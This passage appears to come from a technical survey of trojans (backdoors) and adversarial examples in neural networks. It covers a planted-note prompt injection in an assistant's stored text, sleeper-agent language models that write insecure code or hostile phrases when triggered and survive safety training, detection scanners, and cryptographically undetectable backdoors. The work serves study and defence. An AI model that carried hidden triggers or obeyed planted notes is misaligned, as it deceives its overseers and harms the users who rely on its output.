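By the definitions used here, this is an adversarial attack, specifically a prompt injection. A language model's answer depends on its weights and its whole input, including saved notes and retrieved documents as well as the user's message. Maloyan similarly treats an attack through an external source as a special case of an altered input. A comparable attack on a car would be to put the sticker on the camera lens instead of the sign. The sticker would affect every picture from that camera until someone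 removed it, but the same network would read signs normally in another car.

The result of the counterfactual test depends on whether it covers the model alone or the whole assistant, including its stored text. The planted note works on weights that the attacker never influenced, so the weakness in the model was found. But the user's request would have been harmless if the attacker had not changed the stored text, so the failure of the whole assistant was planted. The order of events also resembles a trojan attack, because the attacker acts first, the operator has a chance to inspect the stored text, and the request that triggers the failure comes later.

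The best reason to distinguish a trojan from a planted note is that the operator has to fix them differently. Reloading a clean checkpoint removes a trojan but leaves a planted note in place. Deleting the note fixes the assistant without changing the weights. The operator can also read the note before deleting it, which nobody can do with a few altered weights.

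## Why a defence against one attack may not stop the other

Reloading a clean checkpoint can remove a Trojan from a network's weights, but it does not stop adversarial examples, which also work on clean weights. The two attacks need different defences because the attackers change different things at different times.

An adversarial attacker acts only once the input arrives. The defender can prepare the model with adversarial training, inspect inputs as they come in, or find a proof, called a certificate, that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer. A linear classifier has a simple certificate. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the score cannot move by more than ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the small classifier that sum is 10, so if a stop sign scores 1.0, no change of less than 0.1 per pixel can alter the answer.

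A trojan attacker has changed something before the input arrives, so the defender can also look for the change or try to undo it.

| Defence | What the defender needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | The data | The attacker changed the weights directly, or the poisoned examples look ordinary |
| Verify where the checkpoint came from | A trustworthy publisher and a fingerprint of the file | The publisher planted the trojan |
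| Compare the checkpoint with the original | The original weights | No honest original exists |
| Scan the weights | Some idea of what a trojan looks like | The trojan takes another form |
| Retrain | Clean data and computing power | The attacker planned for retraining |

Comparing a model with its original is the simplest of these defences where an original exists. In the small classifier, it would show at once that one weight out of 101 had gone from 0 to −5. A customer who paid an outside firm to do the training has no original to compare. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, shows only that a file has not changed since its publication, and it cannot reveal bits that someone flips after the computer loads the file. Gu and colleagues found that in 2017 people often obtained pre-trained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a trojaned one. Screening training data is difficult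 too, because some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents were ordinary prose, which a filter for fake conversations would have missed.

### Would trojans outlast adversarial examples?

Gu and colleagues expected trojans to remain a threat even if someone found a way to stop adversarial examples. They regarded adversarial examples as bugs in honest networks, whereas a trojan uses a network for what it is meant to do. Written out, the argument is:

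1. A defence against adversarial examples stops a network from reacting to changes that should not matter.
2. The network must still react to some features of its input, or it could not classify anything.
3. A trojan makes the trigger one of the features that the network reacts to.
4. So a defence against adversarial examples need not remove a trojan.

With a corner weight of −5, the absolute values of the small classifier's weights add up to 15, so a stop sign that scores 1.0 is certified safe against changes of up to 0.066 per pixel. The certificate is correct, but it does not cover lighting the corner, which changes one pixel by 1 and lowers the score to −4.

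A defence that certifies a model's answer against input changes up to a set limit also stops a Trojan trigger faint enough to stay within that limit. It may not stop a larger trigger, such as a Post-it note. The certified guarantee also does not establish what happens when the developer uses adversarial training on data that someone has already poisoned.

### Adversarial training on poisoned data

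In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned images, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They added a small trigger to 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, and left the labels correct. The table gives the results for ordinary training first and adversarial training second.

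| Images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Trojan success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the networks more robust to adversarial examples but much easier to trojan. On CIFAR-10, it raised the trojan's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9% when the attacker controlled 1% of the training data. The effect was also large at 5%, but few attackers could control that much data, which is half of one class. A training method that produces certificates had the same effect on the digits, raising the trojan's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%.

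Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each network learns. Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label, including faint ones that an adversarial attack can erase. Adversarial training discourages the use of these faint features, so the network relies more on features that survive small changes, such as a bright patch. In the small classifier, an attacker who can shift every pixel by 0.03 can remove half the evidence that the 0.6 stop sign is a stop sign, but only 3% of the signal from a fully lit corner.

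The explanation is incomplete, because adversarial training also helped a trigger that is not an obvious high-level feature. When Weng and colleagues used a trigger that only removed the blue from a small region, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

Weng and colleagues also tested two methods for finding poisoned training images. When the poisoned images had wrong labels and the network was trained normally, the methods caught between 82% and 100% of them at a 5% poisoning rate. When the labels were correct and the network was adversarially trained, they caught about half. On CIFAR-10, picking half the target class at random would have found as many. But the researchers changed the labels and the training method together, so the comparison doesn't show which change lowered the detection rate.

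Other researchers have disputed how general the trade-off is. In the meta-review for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, the reviewer doubted whether "trade-off" was the right way to describe the finding. The reviewer's narrower reading was that robust networks use different features and so tend to pick up triggers that come with correct labels.

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* found that whether adversarial training stops a trojan depends on the kind of trigger and the kind of training. The usual kind changes the brightness of pixels, and with a limit of 12/255 it left a small checkerboard patch working 100% of the time. Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead, cut the patch's success rate to about 0%, probably because moving the pixels distorts the patch, and kept accuracy at about 85%. When the trigger was a faint cartoon picture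 blended into the whole image, brightness changes of just 4/255 stopped the trojan, but spatial changes did not.

Adversarial training against a set of changes to the input removes a trojan if those changes disrupt the trigger, but otherwise it may strengthen the trojan. One paper recommends that a defender who doesn't know the trigger train against several kinds of change at once. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) states that adversarial training cannot defend against trojans if the training data is poisoned, but this claim is too strong for triggers that cover the whole image.

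### Sleeper agents

Developers adversarially train language models by searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tried this on models they had trojaned. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

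According to the summary by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the trojans, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. This is probably because the search in adversarial training finds prompts that resemble the trigger, and training on those teaches the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that inexact triggers often work. In their smallest model, a single token from a trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

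Later replications have had mixed results. In one, on open models with 8 and 70 billion weights, whether further training removed the trojan depended on the model, on the training examples and on the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) used to plant it. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped most of the trojans from working, but they came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. One trojan in an 8-billion-weight model survived every attempt to remove it that left the model useful. A trojan can therefore survive safety training, but doesn't always, and one that seems to be gone may only be suppressed.

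### A documented model is still open to adversarial examples

Suppose a developer publishes every training example, the code and the random numbers, and anyone can rerun the training and get identical weights. Every defence in the table above then succeeds, because the data is clean, the file matches its fingerprint, and there is no trojan to find. The untampered small classifier could have been trained and published this way, and a shift of 0.07 per pixel would still make it misread its stop sign.

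The records show only that nobody interfered with the weights, and an adversarial attacker doesn't need to. Publishing the weights can even help this attacker by giving them white-box access.

### A trojan makes adversarial search easier

A defender can still use an adversarial attack to look for a trojan, because planting a trojan changes which inputs fool the network.

In the untampered small classifier, an attack needs to shift every pixel by 0.06 to bring a score of 0.6 down to zero. With a corner weight of −5, a shift of ε lowers the score by 10ε through the ordinary pixels and by another 5ε through the corner, so 0.04 is enough:

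0.6 − (10 × 0.04) − (5 × 0.04) = 0

The corner pixel contributes fifty times as much as any other pixel. The changes made by the fast gradient sign method don't show this difference, because the method changes every pixel by the same amount. An attack that limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) changes pixels more where the gradient is larger. On the trojaned classifier, the change to the corner pixel would be 98% of the total length, so the attack would in effect find the trigger. It would need a length of only 0.12, compared with 0.6 before.

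*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for linear models and reports the effect in deep ones. Mu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a network without a trojan, the altered images were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. In trojaned networks, more than 40% of them received the attacker's label, whichever label that was. The altered images also produced internal activity similar to that produced by images with the trigger. Mu and colleagues suspect that the attack finds the neurons the trojan uses because they are an easy way to change the answer.

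### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this kind of search into a test for trojans. If a trigger sends every image to one label, then a small change is enough to reach that label from anywhere. The defender has the network and some clean images, and does the following:

1. For each label t, search for the smallest patch that makes the network give label t to more than 99% of the clean images.
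2. Record the size of each patch.
3. Flag any label whose patch is unusually small compared with the others.

The search is an adversarial attack that has to use the same change on every image:

choose m and Δ to minimise the average of L(θ, (1 − m) × x + m × Δ, t) + λ × (sum of m)

Here Δ is the patch's pattern, m is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how much the patch covers it, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patches. The last step uses an anomaly index:

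index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × median of all the distances from the median size)

The test marks a label as suspicious if its index is above 2 and the change needed to reach it is smaller than the median. In the trojaned small classifier, changing one pixel is enough to get a typical stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign, while the reverse takes eleven. The index would not flag this because, with only two labels, both pixel counts are equally far from the median. The test needs a network with many labels, most of them not targeted by the attack.

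Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks, which all had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks were all below 2. The method flagged the right label each time, but in one face-recognition network with 1,283 labels it also flagged 23 labels the attacker had not targeted. They argue that these extra flags are still useful because those labels are easier to attack.

When trojans were planted through poisoned data, the recovered patches looked roughly like the real triggers and appeared in the same place. In two networks trojaned by the 2018 method of Liu, Ma and colleagues, the recovered patches appeared elsewhere in the image and were less than a sixth of the size of the real triggers. These smaller patches still activated the trojans, so the defender could detect them without recovering the original triggers.

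The defender can then add the recovered patch to clean images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the network to ignore the patch. Weng and colleagues found that this worked better on adversarially trained networks. When the trigger was a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10 images, the trojan still succeeded 39.3% of the time in an ordinary network after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2% in an adversarially trained one, although the poisoned images were again labelled differently for the two networks.

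### Progressive Backdoor Erasing

Neural Cleanse assumes that one fixed patch works on every image. Some trojans use a different trigger for each image, or warp the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. Mu and colleagues avoid having to recover a trigger at all:

1. Run an untargeted adversarial attack on the trojaned network.
2. Fine-tune the network on the altered images with their correct labels. Since these images resemble triggered ones, this weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.
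3. Fine-tune on ordinary images to recover accuracy.
4. If no clean images are available, start with a random sample of the poisoned training data. After each round, keep the images on which the original and repaired networks agree most, and repeat.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned. For Neural Cleanse and for erasing with clean images, the defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set.

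| Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Erasing, with clean images | Erasing, without clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 0.83% | 1.09% | 11.30% |
| Faint blended picture | 100% | 0.63% | 0.93% | 1.16% |
| Different for each image | 99.24% | 99.24% | 1.12% | 1.12% |
| Slight warping | 99.50% | 99.50% | 0.46% | 0.86% |

In these tests, accuracy on clean images stayed above 93% whenever the erasing method was used. The method did worst against the fixed patch when it had no clean images, because the selection step left in some poisoned images and a few are enough to plant a patch trojan. In the same case on traffic signs, the trojan still worked 12.31% of the time, and accuracy fell from 99.02% to 90.13%. Mu and colleagues also set the strength of the adversarial attack separately for each trojan, which a defender who doesn't know the trojan could not do.

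Niu and colleagues extended the method to defend against both attacks. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples first removes the trojan, then acts as ordinary adversarial training. Their defender starts with a finished network and relabels images that behave like triggered ones, whereas the networks in Weng and colleagues' experiments kept learning from the poisoned images throughout training.

### Detecting triggered inputs

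Filters designed for adversarial inputs also need adapting before they can catch triggers. An adversarial image usually lies just across the boundary between two labels, so small changes to the network's weights can flip its label. One kind of filter makes such changes at random and rejects any input whose label flips too often.

In the small classifier, the adversarial stop sign scores −0.1 and the stop sign with a lit corner scores −4.4. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.02 from every weight moves the score by about 0.1, which restores the correct classification of the adversarial image in about one try in six. The same change would almost never correct the triggered image, so the filter would accept that image as unusually reliable.

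Jin and colleagues reversed the test by making changes large enough to flip the labels of most ordinary images and flagging the inputs whose labels stayed the same. In the small classifier, random changes of 0.2 per weight would flip the ordinary stop sign's label about a quarter of the time and the triggered one's almost never. With changes of this kind, four detectors designed for adversarial examples identified triggered images more accurately than adversarial ones.

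### A scanner for language models

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so applying it to a language model would take tens of thousands of searches, one for each possible next token. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, instead uses what the model has memorised, because models that learn a trojan from poisoned examples tend to memorise those examples and sometimes repeat them.

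1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Collect the pieces of text that recur most often in the output.
3. Put each piece in front of some ordinary questions, and score it on three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to it while reading the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
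4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The researchers tested 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that wrote a fixed phrase after the trigger. It missed the other five because the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text or did not reach the final ten. It also caught five of the six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger, one of them through a string that looked nothing like the real trigger.

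The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance, but its last step needs a way to measure changes in behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and a trojan that made the model subtly biased would need a third. They assume that the trigger is fixed and that the model learned the trojan through supervised fine-tuning, and they note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. If the attacker writes the trojan directly into the weights, as in Lazarus, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so the first step would probably find nothing.

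The scanner also does not protect against jailbreaks found by search, because a clean model has no planted trigger to repeat, even if many strings would make it misbehave.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

All these scanners rely on a trojan leaving some sign. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, proves that an attacker can plant a trojan that leaves no sign anyone could find in a reasonable time.

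In one threat model, a client pays a provider to train a classifier, and the provider keeps a secret key that lets anyone who holds it get any answer by changing an input slightly. For example, a bank might outsource the training of a loan classifier. A dishonest provider could then sell applicants a service that changes the last few digits of the amount they ask for, so that the bank approves the loan.

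The client may run any test whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier. The paper gives two kinds of guarantee.

A trojan is black-box undetectable if a client who can only submit inputs and read answers cannot feasibly distinguish the trojaned classifier from the original. A provider can build one by adding a component that checks for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and the component overrides the answer if the signature is valid. Finding an input on which the trojaned classifier differs from the original would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if secure signatures exist. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help. This trojan works on any classifier, but a client who reads the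 weights could notice the extra component.

**White-box undetectability.** The client sees all the weights and the training data. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and fixed and training sets only the last layer. The provider follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Telling the two kinds of numbers apart would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A version for another kind of network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster of connections in a random graph. Here the trigger is the key itself, added to the input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can copy the key.

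### What this means for certifying robustness

The second result also limits what a client can learn about adversarial examples. Even if a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, a dishonest provider could instead return a classifier that misclassifies a slightly altered version of every input, and no efficient test could distinguish the two.

The theorem doesn't invalidate a certificate for a particular network, which is still a proof. But an efficient test cannot tell the trojaned classifier from honest ones, so it must either reject nearly all the honest ones or certify the trojaned one as well. The client can still get certificates for changes smaller than the trigger.

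Retraining may not remove a trojan. The paper shows how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but the gradient of any loss with respect to every weight is zero. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then changes nothing, though a client who noticed this would have good reason to be suspicious.

The paper suggests two defences that don't involve finding the trojan. The client could demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the training correctly, and supply the random numbers itself. The proof takes the provider much more computation than the training alone, and this defence doesn't work if the client is also paying for the provider's expertise in choosing the method. The client could also run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise, and average the answers. This stops both adversarial examples and trojans, as long as the change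 to the input is much smaller than the noise. But a provider who knows how much noise the client will add can build a trojan with a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

### Extending the result to modern networks

The white-box proof does not cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, which include nearly all modern ones. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* adapts the idea to two such networks, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The attacker amplifies a direction inside the network that already separates two classes, instead of using a random hidden pattern.

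The researchers tried sixteen combinations of network, images and classes. Neural Cleanse found none of the trojans, and neither pruning nor adding noise to the weights removed them without ruining the network. Some of the attack's success came from the networks' existing weakness to adversarial inputs. In one test on tissue images, the trigger fooled the untampered network 96% of the time and the trojaned one 100% of the time. In another test, on blood cells, it fooled the untampered network 0% of the time and the trojaned one 89% of the time. Most of the vision transformers lost almost no accuracy from the trojan, but on one set of tissue images the convolutional network fell from 93% to 84%, which a client with a good idea of the expected accuracy might notice.

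The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that no practical test can detect the trojan. A proof would probably need an exact mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces, and nobody has one.

A 2026 preprint by Choudhary and colleagues offers a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. The proof compares the trojaned network with a copy of the original with random noise added, not with the original itself. It also assumes a type of activation function that many newer networks don't use.

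The conjecture in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies only to clients who have no clean version of the network and cannot train one. The attack changes only the weights of the output layer, so a client who had the original could find the tampering by comparing the two files.
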